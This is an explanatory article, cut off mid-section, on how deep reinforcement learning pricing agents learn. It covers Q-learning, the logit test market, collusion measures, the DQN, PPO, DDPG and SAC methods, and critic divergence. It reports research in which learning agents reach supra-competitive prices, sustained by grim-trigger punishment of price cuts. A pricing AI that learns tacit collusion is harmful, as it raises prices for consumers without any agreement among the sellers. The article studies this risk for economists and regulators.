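# Deep reinforcement learning agents that set prices: how they learn, and why they are hard to predict and steer

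## What game does a pricing agent play, and what counts as a high price?

A pricing agent is a computer program that repeatedly sets a seller's price and learns from the resulting profit. Its owner gives it no pricing rule, so it develops its own way of pricing by trying prices, observing its sales and its rivals' prices, and adjusting. Economists and competition authorities study these programs because several of them in one market may reach prices above the competitive level, even though the sellers have made no agreement and the programs exchange no messages. Most of the evidence comes from computer simulations. Many of these simulations use the same small market, with two sellers and a single demand equation, so the usual definition of a "high price" in this research is based on calculations for that market.

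### Rules, demand estimates and learned policies

Much pricing software follows a rule that a person wrote. *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) describes an early example from the online bookseller Books.com. When a customer showed interest in a book, the program looked up the price at Amazon, Barnes and Noble and Borders and charged slightly less than the lowest of them. A program like this, or one that matches the cheapest rival, reacts quickly, but anyone who reads its rule can work out what it will charge in any situation. After a roundtable on algorithms and competition, the OECD (2023) noted that many pricing algorithms are this simple and do not learn.

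A demand-estimating program uses past sales to estimate how many units would sell at each price, then calculates the most profitable price. Some commercial software also accounts for competitors' expected reactions, according to an OECD (2025) note for the G7. The program learns only demand, and a person chose the calculation that turns demand into a price. The estimate can be wrong if the program ignores rivals' prices. If rivals happen to raise their prices in the same weeks as the program raises its own, few customers leave. Customers then look less sensitive to price than they are, and the program charges too much. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a known way for prices to rise by mistake rather than by strategy.

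Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program takes actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and comes to favour the actions that scored well. For a pricing agent, the score is profit. The agent has no preset pricing rule and needs no explicit estimate of demand. Whether it ends up undercutting, matching or ignoring its rival depends on which of these was profitable while it was learning, which depends partly on what the rival was doing at the time.

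### State, reward, policy and the table of values

Before each decision, the agent observes a *state*, which in most of the experiments is the last price of every seller. It picks a price, customers respond, and the agent receives its profit for the period, the *reward*. Its *policy* maps states to prices, or to probabilities over prices. One example is "If both sellers charged 1.925 last time, charge 1.925; otherwise charge 1.473", although a learned policy can rarely be stated in one sentence. The agent tries to maximize the sum of all future profits, where each period counts δ times as much as the one before it (δ is the discount factor). With δ at 0.95, the value Calvano and colleagues use, a steady profit of 0.337 per period is worth 0.337 / (1 − 0.95), or about 6.7.

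*Tabular Q-learning*, which the computer scientist Watkins proposed in 1989, keeps the agent's experience in a table with a row for each state and a column for each price. Each cell holds an estimate: the total discounted profit from charging this price in this state and pricing as well as possible from then on. Calvano and colleagues allowed each of two sellers 15 prices. That makes 225 possible states, and 225 rows of 15 columns make 3,375 cells. After every period the agent changes one cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

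new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best value in the next state's row)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. For example, with α = 0.15, an agent's table might give a certain price cut a value of 6.7. The agent makes the cut and earns 0.41, an excellent profit for one period. But the cut also changes the state, which records last period's prices, and the best value in the new state's row might be only 6.0. The updated estimate is 0.85 × 6.7 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 6.0), or about 6.61, so it falls despite the high profit. In this way the agent can account for a rival's later reaction without an explicit model of the rival. The reaction lowers the value of the states that follow a cut, and the updates carry that lower value back to the cut itself.

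An agent that always charged the price with the highest value would never find out whether the others were better than it thought. So it has to *explore*, meaning try prices that do not currently look best. Commonly, the agent charges a random price with probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise. Calvano and colleagues let ε shrink over time. At the rate they use in their main experiment, two decisions in three are still random after 100,000 periods, and about one in fifty after a million. Exploration reduces profit while it lasts, and it takes a long time because the agent must visit each cell many times and learns nothing about a cell from its neighbours. The table grows to about 50,000 cells with three sellers and over 750,000 with four, which is one reason to replace it with a neural network.

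### The standard test market

The game itself is a form of Bertrand competition, the economists' name for a market in which sellers compete by setting prices at the same moment. In the textbook version the products are identical, the cheapest seller takes every customer, and undercutting pushes the price down to cost. The standard test market is gentler. Two sellers offer products that differ a little, so that a seller who charges somewhat more keeps some of its customers. Seller i gets this share of all potential buyers:

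q_i = exp((a − p_i)/m) / (exp((a − p_1)/m) + exp((a − p_2)/m) + 1)

This is *logit demand*. Here p_1 and p_2 are the two prices, a = 2 is the quality of both products, and m = 0.25 measures how different the products are (as m approaches zero they become perfect substitutes). Each unit costs the seller 1, so profit is (p_i − 1) × q_i. The 1 at the end of the formula stands for the option of buying nothing. As *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out, this option makes the monopoly price unique and finite. Without it, two sellers who raised their prices together would never lose a customer, and the most profitable common price would have no limit. Calvano and colleagues made this set-up standard, partly because economists had already fitted logit demand to many real industries. Researchers still use the same kind of market to study newer programs. *Algorithmic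 Collusion at Test Time* (2026) runs large language models, Q-learning and a simpler trial-and-error method through a logit pricing game.

The *competitive price* is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, the price from which neither seller gains by moving alone. A seller that raises its price slightly earns more on each unit and sells fewer units, and with logit demand the two effects cancel when

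p − 1 = m / (1 − q)

where q is the seller's own share. At a common price of 1.473 each seller has 47.1% of potential buyers, and 0.25 / 0.529 gives 0.473, so the condition holds. The *monopoly price* maximises the two sellers' joint profit. The same condition applies, with the joint share in place of q, because two sellers who move together lose customers only to the option of not buying and never to each other. At 1.925 the joint share is 73.0%, and 0.25 / 0.270 gives 0.925. Each seller earns 0.223 at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price, the figures that Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also give. Even the competitive price lies 47% above cost. A healthy margin in this market is no sign that competition has failed, since each seller has some customers who prefer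 its product.

Both sellers earn more when they both charge 1.925 than when they both charge 1.473, but either can raise its profit by cutting its price while the other stays at 1.925. The best price against a rival at 1.925 is about 1.66. A seller that cuts to 1.66 serves 62% of potential buyers, and its profit rises from 0.337 to 0.41 while the rival's falls to 0.20. If the rival looks only at the coming period, its best reply to 1.66 is about 1.55. The best reply to that is about 1.51, then 1.49, and so on down to 1.473.

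### What repetition makes possible

That slide in prices assumes that sellers consider only the next period. Pricing agents compete in the same market repeatedly, so a price cut that raises profit today may lower total profit once the rival reacts.

Under the policy quoted earlier, a seller charges 1.925 if both sellers did so last period, and 1.473 otherwise. If both sellers follow it, they stay at 1.925. A seller that cuts to 1.66 gains about 0.074 once, then earns 0.223 instead of 0.337 in every later period. With δ = 0.95, the total value of cutting is about 4.6, against 6.7 for keeping the price at 1.925. Economists call this policy a *grim trigger* because one departure ends the high price for good. Calvano and colleagues calculate that it deters the cut whenever δ exceeds about 0.4. The profits above give a matching threshold of 0.39, which is the one-off gain of 0.074 divided by the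 gap of 0.189 between the cutter's profit of 0.41 and the competitive profit of 0.223.

A punishment can deter price cuts without lasting forever. Under a milder policy, each seller charges 1.925 if both charged the same price last period and 1.473 if they did not. After a cut, both sellers charge 1.473 for one period, and because their prices then match, they return to 1.925. The seller that cut its price loses 0.115 in that period, or 0.109 after discounting, which is more than the 0.074 it gained from the cut. The milder policy therefore also deters price cuts, but only if the sellers have a δ of at least about 0.65.

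In both cases the threat has to be part of the policy. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) contrasts grim triggers with "naive collusion", in which sellers keep to a high price whatever happens. Naive collusion is not an equilibrium unless the price is already the one-period equilibrium price, since a rival can undercut it without being punished. Under a standard condition on the discount factor, grim-trigger policies are *subgame perfect*, meaning that following them is in each seller's interest after every possible history, including one in which a seller has just cut its price. This kind of deterrence fails if agents have no memory, because they cannot make their prices depend on what a rival did, or if δ = 0, because they give no weight to future losses. Remembering only the last period's prices is enough for either example policy.

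The same threats would also hold both sellers at 1.80 or 1.60, and staying at 1.473 forever is an equilibrium too, so this reasoning does not single out 1.925. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) states the general result, known as the *folk theorem* of repeated games. If the players are patient enough, equilibrium can sustain a wide range of payoffs, including any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could force it down to. Unequal prices and regular price cycles can qualify. The theorem is therefore not much help in predicting what two learning agents will charge, because it leaves open which equilibrium they reach and whether they reach one at all.

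### Two yardsticks, and what they leave out

Researchers usually report where an outcome lies between the competitive level, which they set to 0, and the monopoly level, which they set to 1. *Profit gain* does this with average profit:

(average profit − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223)

*Price gain* does it with the average price:

(average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

Calvano and colleagues report profit gain. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, report price gain and call it a collusion index. Deng and colleagues give both. The two numbers differ a good deal, as the test market shows when both sellers charge the same price:

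| Common price | Price gain | Profit per seller | Profit gain | Potential buyers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0 | 0.223 | 0 | 6% |
| 1.586 | 0.25 | 0.267 | 0.39 | 9% |
| 1.699 | 0.50 | 0.304 | 0.71 | 13% |
| 1.776 | 0.67 | 0.322 | 0.87 | 17% |
| 1.925 | 1 | 0.337 | 1 | 27% |

Profit gain is higher than price gain because joint profit is nearly flat around the monopoly price. The rise from 1.776 to 1.925 covers a third of the whole distance in price but adds only an eighth of the extra profit. Confusing the two measures can make similar results appear to conflict. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who rebuilt the experiment of Calvano and colleagues, report an average gain of 0.67, compared with 0.85 in the original. The market outcomes are almost the same, because the 0.67 is a price gain, at an average price of about 1.775, while the 0.85 is a profit gain.

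When the sellers charge different prices, no formula converts one measure into the other. With one seller at 1.66 and the other at 1.925, the average price is about 1.79 and the profit gain is 0.72. If both charged 1.79, the profit gain would be 0.89. Small gains also call for caution, because agents with a fixed list of prices may be unable to charge exactly 1.473. On the 15-price list of Calvano and colleagues, two sellers who settle on the nearest price above 1.473 have a profit gain of about 12%.

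Neither yardstick shows why a price is high. Kephart and colleagues simulated five sellers, all using a very crude program that keeps moving its price in the same direction until profit falls, then reverses. The program has no information about buyers or rivals. The five sellers earned an average of 0.0387 each, in a market where a cartel would earn 0.05 and sellers who played the one-period equilibrium earned 0.0129. By the formula above, that is a profit gain of about 0.70. Yet the program had no way to defend those high prices against a rival. When the researchers replaced one of the five with a program that computes the best price against its rivals' current ones, the newcomer earned 0.069 and the other four sellers' profits fell to 0.0225 each.

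Authors disagree about whether to call such an outcome collusion. Calvano and colleagues say collusion requires a scheme of reward and punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable, because high prices alone may only show that the programs failed to optimise. Bichler and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" for any outcome above the one-period equilibrium that learning algorithms produce without instructions to do so, and Deng and colleagues use the term similarly. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites recent work that warns against conflating high prices with collusion. *Supra-competitive price* is the neutral term for any price above the competitive one, whatever its cause. The distinction matters because a price protected by the threat of punishment can survive a clever newcomer, whereas in Kephart and colleagues' market one such newcomer ruined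 the other four.

All of these measures need a known competitive price, which a simulated market conveniently provides. A real seller seldom knows its rivals' costs or the full demand curve, and an outside investigator knows even less. Bichler and colleagues give two arguments for using a simple model with fixed sellers and steady demand. They argue that if high prices don't emerge in this model, they should be less likely in a messier market, and that if they do emerge, this strongly suggests the phenomenon isn't confined to the model. The first argument seems sound, but the second draws a strong conclusion from a market in which only the two prices ever change. Calvano and colleagues claim less for their own simulations, which they present as a proof of concept.

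### From pricebots to deep agents

Research on learning sellers began with the "pricebots" that Kephart and his colleagues at IBM simulated around 2000. In one of their markets, two Q-learning sellers earned more than two short-sighted ones because they broke off price wars early. Their policies never fully settled, an outcome that Kephart and Tesauro (2000), in *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots*, called "pseudo-convergent". The two sellers come close to a lopsided pair of policies, but a small error remains in their estimated values. Ordinary Q-learning, with a single learner, has no counterpart to this. The IBM group also saw that the table of estimated values would become unmanageable with more sellers. They tried neural networks, but these approximated the table poorly and took very long to train, so Sridharan and Tesauro, in *Multi-Agent Q-Learning and Regression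 Trees for Automated Pricing Decisions*, used regression trees, which split the possible prices into regions and give each region one estimate. In 2008 Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learning firms that choose quantities instead of prices also restrict output and so keep prices up. Calvano and colleagues brought the subject to a wide audience in economics in 2020. They still used tables, but examined the policies behind the prices. By then neural networks had mastered Atari games and Go, and pricing researchers took up the same methods. Deng and colleagues compared two of them, deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimisation, with tabular Q-learning in the logit market, and found that tabular Q-learning produced the higher prices.

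## How does a deep learning agent turn sales data into prices?

A deep learning agent replaces the table used in tabular Q-learning with a neural network. The network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and it uses the same weights for every combination of prices. It takes prices as inputs and returns an estimate, and training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the estimate closer to a target. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, gave each pricing agent a network that takes the last two prices and returns 15 values, one for each price the agent can charge. This network has 1,568 weights, compared with 3,375 cells in the table. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, let his agents charge any price within a range, and the network that sets the price has more than a million weights. All the pricing agents in this section worked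 in simulated markets.

### One pricing cycle

Frick's agent uses two kinds of network. The *actor* chooses the price, and the *critic* estimates how much profit a price will bring in the long run. Suppose both sellers charged 1.70 last period. The actor takes in the two prices and returns the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve. The agent draws a number from that curve, squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1 and rescales it to a price between 1.43 and 1.97, slightly wider than the range from the competitive to the monopoly price. Because the draw is random, the same state can lead to a price of 1.72 one time and 1.68 another.

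The rival charges 1.70 again, customers respond, and the agent earns a profit of 0.30. It saves a record of the old state (1.70 and 1.70), its own price (1.72), the profit (0.30) and the new state (1.72 and 1.70). The record goes into the *replay buffer*, which holds the latest 100,000 records.

The agent then draws 128 records at random from the buffer and trains on those, so the sale it has just made may not be among them. Frick gives two reasons for this. Consecutive records resemble each other, since each begins where the previous one ended, and the standard training method assumes independent examples. Random draws also let the agent use each record many times. In a run of 50,000 periods, the length Frick focuses on, the buffer never fills up, so the agent is still training on its earliest random prices at the end. This is a problem if the rival has changed its pricing since then.

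The agent uses the 128 records first to correct the critic's estimates and then to adjust the actor towards prices to which the critic assigns higher values. The next period therefore begins with a slightly different actor. A textbook-style survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the same cycle in pseudocode but does not specify the number of training rounds per action. Frick's agent does one round for each price it sets.

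### What one update changes

The critic's target has the same form as in tabular Q-learning:

target = profit just earned + δ × estimated value of the next state

Suppose the critic's estimate was 5.00 for charging 1.72 in this state and is 5.10 for the next state. With δ at 0.95, the target is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.10, or 5.145, and the error is 0.145. In a table with a learning rate of 0.15, the update changes one cell from 5.00 to about 5.022 and leaves the other 3,374 unchanged.

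A network has no cell to change. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the error and to how strongly that weight affects the estimate, and every other estimate that depends on the weight moves too. A straight line is enough to show the effect. Let the estimated value of a price be b + w × x, where x counts steps of 0.1 above 1.70, and start with b = 5.00 and w = 0, so that every price has a value of 5.00. The agent charges 1.90, where x is 2, and finds the same error of 0.145. With a learning rate of 0.15, b rises by about 0.022 and w by about 0.044. The estimates become:

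| Price | Before | After | Did the agent charge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 5.00 | 4.93 | No |
| 1.70 | 5.00 | 5.02 | No |
| 1.90 | 5.00 | 5.11 | Yes |

After one good result at 1.90, the agent rates 1.50 lower, although it has no new evidence about 1.50. A real network fits a curve instead of this straight line, so its side effects are harder to predict, but they arise in the same way.

This spillover also makes deep agents learn faster. A tabular agent updates its table one cell at a time, and Frick calculates that visiting each cell 20 times on average would take 67,500 periods, even if the agent only explored. A network also uses each experience to update its estimates for neighbouring prices. Hettich's deep agents began to raise their prices after about 20,000 periods, whereas the tabular agents in the best-known earlier experiment took 850,000 periods on average to finish learning.

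Applying what was learned at one price to nearby prices helps only when those prices have similar consequences. If a rival punishes any price below 1.925, then 1.925 and 1.92 lead to very different outcomes, but a network trained only on 1.925 will at first value them almost equally.

Hettich describes these side effects as a trade-off. His network has fewer weights than the table has cells, so it cannot get every value exactly right, and improving one estimate makes others worse. That argument does not apply directly to Frick's much larger networks, but size alone doesn't remove the side effects. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often one training step changes the preferred action of agents that play Atari video games. In a typical run, a single step changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states. They had asked more than 50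 practitioners how many steps such a change would take, and the median answer was 1,000. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states at every step after the agent's score had stopped improving.

To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues fixed the training data, and then the targets, but the changes continued at a similar rate. The rate fell sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear model. They conclude that rapid change needs both a network in which each update can affect every state and a noisy learning process. Changes were also more common where the best and second-best actions had similar values.

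That last finding matters for pricing because nearby prices earn nearly the same profit. Against a rival at 1.925 in the standard test market, charging 1.70 instead of the best one-period price of 1.66 reduces immediate profit by only about 0.002 per period. The critic's estimates are around 5 or 6, so an error of a few hundredths of one percent can reverse the ranking of the two prices. The 10% figure comes from Atari games, though, and may not carry over to a market, where a rival sees the new price and learns from it.

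The actor and critic can also disturb each other. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines *churn* as the change in a network's output for states that were not in the training batch. It describes how churn in the critic shifts the actor, which then biases the critic's next update. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) argues that policies settle and the data become nearly stationary as training goes on. Given the Pong result, though, a steady score is weak evidence of a steady policy.

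A network can also lose what it has learned. Once two agents settle on a price, nearly all new records are of that price, so training gradually stops covering anything else. Deng and colleagues warn that deep Q-networks may move away from a seemingly stable policy for this reason, even while profits are steady. Frick's agents that had learned to punish price cuts tended to keep that behaviour until the buffer held only identical experiences.

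### Four deep methods

Pricing researchers mostly use four methods. They differ in what the networks learn, where the randomness comes from and how long a record stays useful.

| Method | What the networks learn | What it stores | How it explores | Does it reuse old data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network (DQN) | A value for each price on a list | Replay buffer | Charges a random price with a shrinking probability | Yes |
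| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | A probability for each price, and an estimate of how good each choice was | A recent batch from the current policy | Draws prices from those probabilities | Hardly at all |
| Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) | One price for each state, and the value of any price | Replay buffer | Adds random noise to its chosen price | Yes |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | A bell curve of prices for each state, and the value of any price | Replay buffer | Draws from the curve, and earns a bonus for staying random | Yes |

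A *deep Q-network* is the most similar to the table. The agent feeds the last prices into the network, gets an estimated value for every price on its list and charges the price with the highest estimate, so it has no separate actor. In Hettich's version, the probability that the agent picks a random price starts near 100%, falls to 1.5% halfway through the run and ends near 0.02%.

The target contains the network's own estimate of the next state's value, so each training step also changes the target. To slow this down, the agent computes targets with a *target network*, an older copy of the network that it updates only at intervals. Frick instead updates the copy gradually, moving it 0.1% of the way towards the current critic after each step, so closing half the gap takes about 700 steps.

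A deep Q-network may keep experimenting with prices even without random price choices. Schaul and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and removed random actions after a short opening phase. In many games, the agents learned about as well as before, because their preferred action kept changing anyway. Performance often collapsed when the researchers also suppressed those changes.

*Proximal policy optimisation* works directly on the probabilities. It raises the probability of prices that did better than expected and lowers the rest, but limits how far each update can go. The objective, as Deng and colleagues give it, is the average of

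min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here r is the new probability of the chosen price divided by the old one, A is the *advantage* (how much better the price did than expected), and ε sets the limit (it is not the exploration probability of Q-learning). Suppose ε = 0.2 and the agent previously charged a certain price 10% of the time. If that price did better than expected, raising its probability above 12% does not increase the objective any further. If it did worse, the same is true of lowering its probability below 8%.

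This method is *on-policy*, meaning it learns only from prices that the current policy chose. When the policy changes, the old records don't show how the new one performs, so the agent needs fresh sales for nearly every update. The other three methods are *off-policy* and can also learn from prices that an earlier policy chose. Frick notes that on-policy methods are simpler and often take less computing time, but perform worse when data are hard to get, as they are for a seller who has to wait for customers.

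*Deep deterministic policy gradient* handles prices on a continuous scale, where the agent can't compare every possible price. The actor returns a single price for each state, and the critic estimates the value of any price in that state. If the critic's estimate rises from 5.10 at a price of 1.60 to 5.11 at 1.61, training moves the actor's price in that state slightly upwards. The actor's price moves in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, even where that estimate is wrong. Murthy and Pandey (2026), in *Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing*, used this method with a buffer of 50,000 records. Their agents added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.20 at first and 0.02 after about 11,500 steps. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, call the method extremely difficult to stabilise and very sensitive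 to its settings.

The same group had introduced *soft actor-critic* earlier that year, in *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), to get the reuse of old data without that fragility. The agent maximises profit plus a reward for unpredictability:

expected sum over all periods of [ profit + τ × H(policy in the current state) ]

H is *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the policy's prices are. It equals the average of −log(probability density of the price chosen). The *temperature* τ sets how much profit the agent will give up for more varied prices. Setting τ to 0 gives the ordinary objective.

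In its ideal form, the method gives each price a probability proportional to exp(estimated value / τ). If two prices have estimated values of 5.10 and 5.00, the agent charges the one with the higher estimate 52% of the time at τ = 1, 73% at τ = 0.1, and practically always at τ = 0.01. For a given τ, the agent experiments more when the critic's estimates are closer together.

A fixed temperature is a problem because its effect depends on the units of profit. An agent that records profit in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would weigh variety a thousand times more heavily at the same τ. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore let the agent adjust the temperature. The designer chooses a target for the entropy, and τ rises when the policy's average entropy is below the target and falls when it is above. Frick sets the target at −1. For a bell curve, that means a standard deviation of about 0.09,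 or roughly 0.024 in price if the entropy is measured on the actor's scale from −1 to 1. His agents never settle on exactly one price while learning. To test them, he freezes the actor and has it charge the mean of the curve.

Haarnoja and colleagues report that soft actor-critic performs similarly across random seeds on simulated and real robots. In pricing, however, Frick's runs with the same family of methods end at widely different profits.

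### Why a discount factor fits frequent pricing badly

A discount factor applies to each period, and for pricing software a period may be very short. Frick uses δ = 0.99 with a new price every half hour. A year has 17,520 half hours, so profit a year away is multiplied by 0.99^17,520, or about 10^-77, and counts for almost nothing. Profit a week away counts for only about 3% of its value. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same limit as a horizon of 1 / (1 − δ) periods, beyond which a discounting agent fails to optimise. For Frick's agent, the horizon is 100 periods, or about two days.

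Setting δ closer to 1 creates a numerical problem. For a dollar next year to count as 95 cents today, the half-hourly factor would have to be about 0.999997. A steady profit of 0.337 per period is then worth roughly 115,000, while the one-period gain from undercutting a rival at the monopoly price is only 0.074, less than a millionth of that. The critic would have to estimate these large values almost perfectly to tell a good price from a bad one.

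Murthy and Pandey tie the discount to elapsed time, so an agent that reprices more often does not discount future rewards more heavily. But a realistic annual discount rate would still produce very large estimates of total future reward.

Hettich and Frick also make a more basic objection, drawing on work by Naik and colleagues. A table can hold a policy that is at least as good as every other policy in every state, but a network usually can't represent that policy, so the agent has to choose among imperfect ones. Policy A may then have the higher discounted profit after a price war and policy B after a calm week, and the discounted objective does not determine which is better overall.

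*Average-reward* learning ranks policies by a single number, their long-run profit per period:

average profit = limit, as N grows, of (profit in period 1 + ... + profit in period N) / N

The critic now estimates how much more than this average the agent will earn, in total, after charging a given price. The target becomes

target = profit just earned − average profit + estimated value of the next state

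Suppose the agent estimates its average profit at 0.28, earns 0.30, and values the next state at 0.10. The target is 0.30 − 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.12. If the critic's old estimate was 0.05, the error is 0.07, and the critic moves towards the target as before. The agent also adds a small fraction of the error to its estimate of average profit. At Frick's rate of 0.01, that estimate rises from 0.28 to 0.2807. This method uses no discount factor, and the values stay small because the agent subtracts the average every period.

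Hettich tested the two versions of a deep Q-network against a rival with a fixed rule. The rival copied the agent's last price, but charged the lowest possible price if the agent had undercut it. Both versions' profits rose over 1,000 periods, but the discounting agent's kept oscillating, while the other agent's rose smoothly to a nearly optimal level. Hettich takes the oscillation as a sign that the discounted problem is badly defined. The test used only ten runs of each version and one rival, so other causes, such as the choice of settings, remain possible. Many agents do learn with a discount, including those of Deng and colleagues. Adamczyk and colleagues found that a discounting soft actor-critic could solve a swimming task on which discounting methods often fail, but only after careful tuning of the discount factor.

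Average-reward learning gives no extra weight to earlier profits, which is a drawback for a firm that needs profits this quarter. Any finite stretch of losses, however long, has zero weight in the long-run average. An agent with this objective is also as patient as possible, and the threat of retaliation deters price cuts most easily when agents are patient.

### Simulated markets, sales records and live customers

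A seller could train an agent in a simulator, on past sales records, or on live customers. Each source of data introduces different errors.

A simulator quickly supplies millions of periods of training data, and bad prices lose no real money. But the learned policy is only as good as the simulated customers and rivals. If the real rival reacts differently, a policy that was optimal in the simulator may do badly, and this won't show until the agent sets prices in the real market. Adamczyk and colleagues warn that fully trained agents that always take the same action in a given state may become useless when conditions differ from training, and recommend policies that keep some randomness.

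A smaller version of the same idea puts a demand model, based on economic theory, inside the learning method. After each period, the agent uses the model to calculate the profit it would have made at prices it did not charge, and updates its estimates for all the prices together. These calculations are accurate only if the demand model is accurate. Frick reports that this method greatly speeds up learning in work by Asker and colleagues.

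Training on past records, often called *offline learning*, avoids both the simulator and the cost of experiments. But the records cover only prices that someone has charged. If a seller has always charged between 1.45 and 1.55, a network trained on its records will still return a value for 1.90, but that value is a guess. If the guess is too high, it may also raise the estimates for other prices, because the usual training target uses the highest estimated value among the possible next prices. A live agent would eventually charge 1.90 and see the result, but an offline agent can't, so the error remains.

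Evidence for this comes from an Atari experiment by Ostrovski and colleagues, described by Schaul and colleagues, in which an agent failed to learn adequately from data generated by another copy of the same agent. Even a copy of a successful agent became unstable, and sometimes collapsed, when it kept training on data from its own earlier, frozen policy. The agents apparently needed to act on their mistakes to correct them. Price records, unlike the Atari data, also reflect how rivals responded to the old pricing policy, and those rivals may respond differently to a new one.

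An agent that learns live faces the seller's actual customers and rivals, but it learns slowly and its experiments cost money. In the standard test market, a seller that charges random prices against a rival at the competitive price earns about 0.18 per period instead of 0.223, a fifth less. Frick's 50,000 periods would take nearly six years at one price an hour. A seller can't simply shorten the period, because customers need time to react before profit reflects the effect of the price. If sales arrive late, the agent credits them to the wrong price.

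One compromise is to combine the sources. Frick suggests testing whether an agent trained in one run could be adjusted to a new rival that starts learning from scratch, but leaves this to future work.

Most pricing experiments don't fit neatly into any of the three. Their agents learn from each sale as it happens, as they would in a live market, but the market is simulated. Within the experiment, the simulation's demand formula is the true one, and it never changes. The agents therefore don't face errors from a simulator that differs from the real market or from missing data in a sales record, and no one loses money when they try a bad price. These experiments don't show how such errors would change the prices that deep agents reach.

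### When the critic diverges

Sometimes the critic's estimates grow further and further from the truth, which is called *critic divergence*. This can happen because the target includes the critic's own estimate. Suppose the critic overvalues a certain price by 1.0, and spillover through the shared weights makes it overvalue the next state by 1.2. The target is then too high by 0.95 × 1.2, or 1.14, so training towards it increases the original error. If the pattern repeats, the error nearly quadruples in ten rounds. The actor worsens the problem by moving towards the overvalued prices.

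When value estimates are stored in a table, raising one doesn't change the others, and a discount factor of 0.95 shrinks an error of 1.0 in the next state's value to 0.95 in the target. Average-reward learning lacks this shrinking effect, as Adamczyk and colleagues acknowledge, so it has weaker guarantees that the estimates will converge.

Murthy and Pandey saw what appears to be critic divergence in a pricing market. Their market is the standard one with all prices lowered by 1, so the competitive price is 0.473 and the monopoly price is 0.925. Sellers reprice at random moments and see each other's prices with a delay. When each seller repriced five times per unit of time on average, with a delay of one unit, prices in two of five runs spiralled up to a price gain above 1.9. The other three runs ended with a gain of about 0.35.

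A price gain of 1.9 corresponds to an average price of about 1.33. If both sellers charge that, each earns about 0.23, barely more than at the competitive price and far less than at the monopoly price. The sellers charge these prices because their critics' estimates are wrong, not because they have found a joint policy that exploits customers. Both would earn more by charging less, whether they moved alone or together.

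The mean price gain across the five runs was 1.03, which looks like almost perfect monopoly pricing, but no run ended near that level. Murthy and Pandey classify the divergence as a failure separate from collusion and exclude this setting from their comparisons.

They suspect that frequent repricing fills the buffer with similar records before it holds enough variety. They did not test this explanation, and the other delays they tried at the same repricing rate produced no such breakdown, so speed can't be the whole cause. They suggest fewer training steps per price change, a critic with more conservative estimates, and soft actor-critic as possible remedies. Frick's agents already have a second critic, a common safeguard, and average the two critics' estimates to reduce overvaluation.

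## What changes when the rivals are learning too?

A seller's profit depends on its rival's price as well as its own. If the rival is also a learning agent, its policy keeps changing, which changes the profit the first agent can expect from each price. An environment that changes in this way is *non-stationary*.

### A moving target

The standard proof that tabular Q-learning finds the best policy applies to one learner in a fixed environment. Each time the agent charges a given price in a given state, the probabilities of each profit and next state must be the same. A rival with a fixed policy meets this condition, even if its prices are partly random, as long as they depend only on the state that the agent observes. A rival that is still learning violates it, because the probability that it charges a given price in the same state changes as it learns.

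Suppose both sellers in the standard test market charged 1.925 last period, and the agent considers cutting its price to 1.66. If the rival stays at 1.925 regardless, the agent can earn 0.41 every period by cutting. With δ at 0.95, the cut is worth about 8.2, compared with 6.7 for holding at 1.925. If the rival instead learns to answer any cut by charging 1.473 permanently, the same cut is worth only about 4.6, so holding is better, even though customers and costs have not changed. The agent's table still lists the cut's value as 8.2.

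Correcting that estimate costs money, because the agent has to make the losing cut again. At a learning rate of 0.15, it would need four more cuts to bring the estimate below 6.7, even if every new target were 4.6. The real targets would fall more slowly, since they include old estimates for later states. The rival also learns from these cuts, so its policy may have changed again by the time the agent has corrected its estimate.

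Exploration adds to the problem. Early in training, the rival charges mostly random prices, so its next price hardly depends on what the agent just did. The rival isn't yet punishing price cuts, so the agent can't learn to expect punishment.

If both policies stop changing, each agent faces a fixed environment again. But the proof for a single learner doesn't guarantee that they will stop, and theorists have proved that certain learning methods never settle in some games.

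### Copies, training partners and strangers

*Self-play* can mean two ways of training. In self-play against copies, one policy sets both sellers' prices, so the agent trains only against itself, and every update also changes its opponent. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, which Luo, Schoepflin and Wang presented at a conference on multi-agent systems in May 2026, includes a variant of this. A large language model set new prices with a record in its prompt of earlier pricing rounds against the same model.

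Most pricing experiments, including those of Calvano and colleagues, instead train separate agents together. Each agent has its own table or networks and makes its own random choices, although the agents usually run the same algorithm with the same settings. They can learn different policies, but each policy is adapted to the particular partner it trained with.

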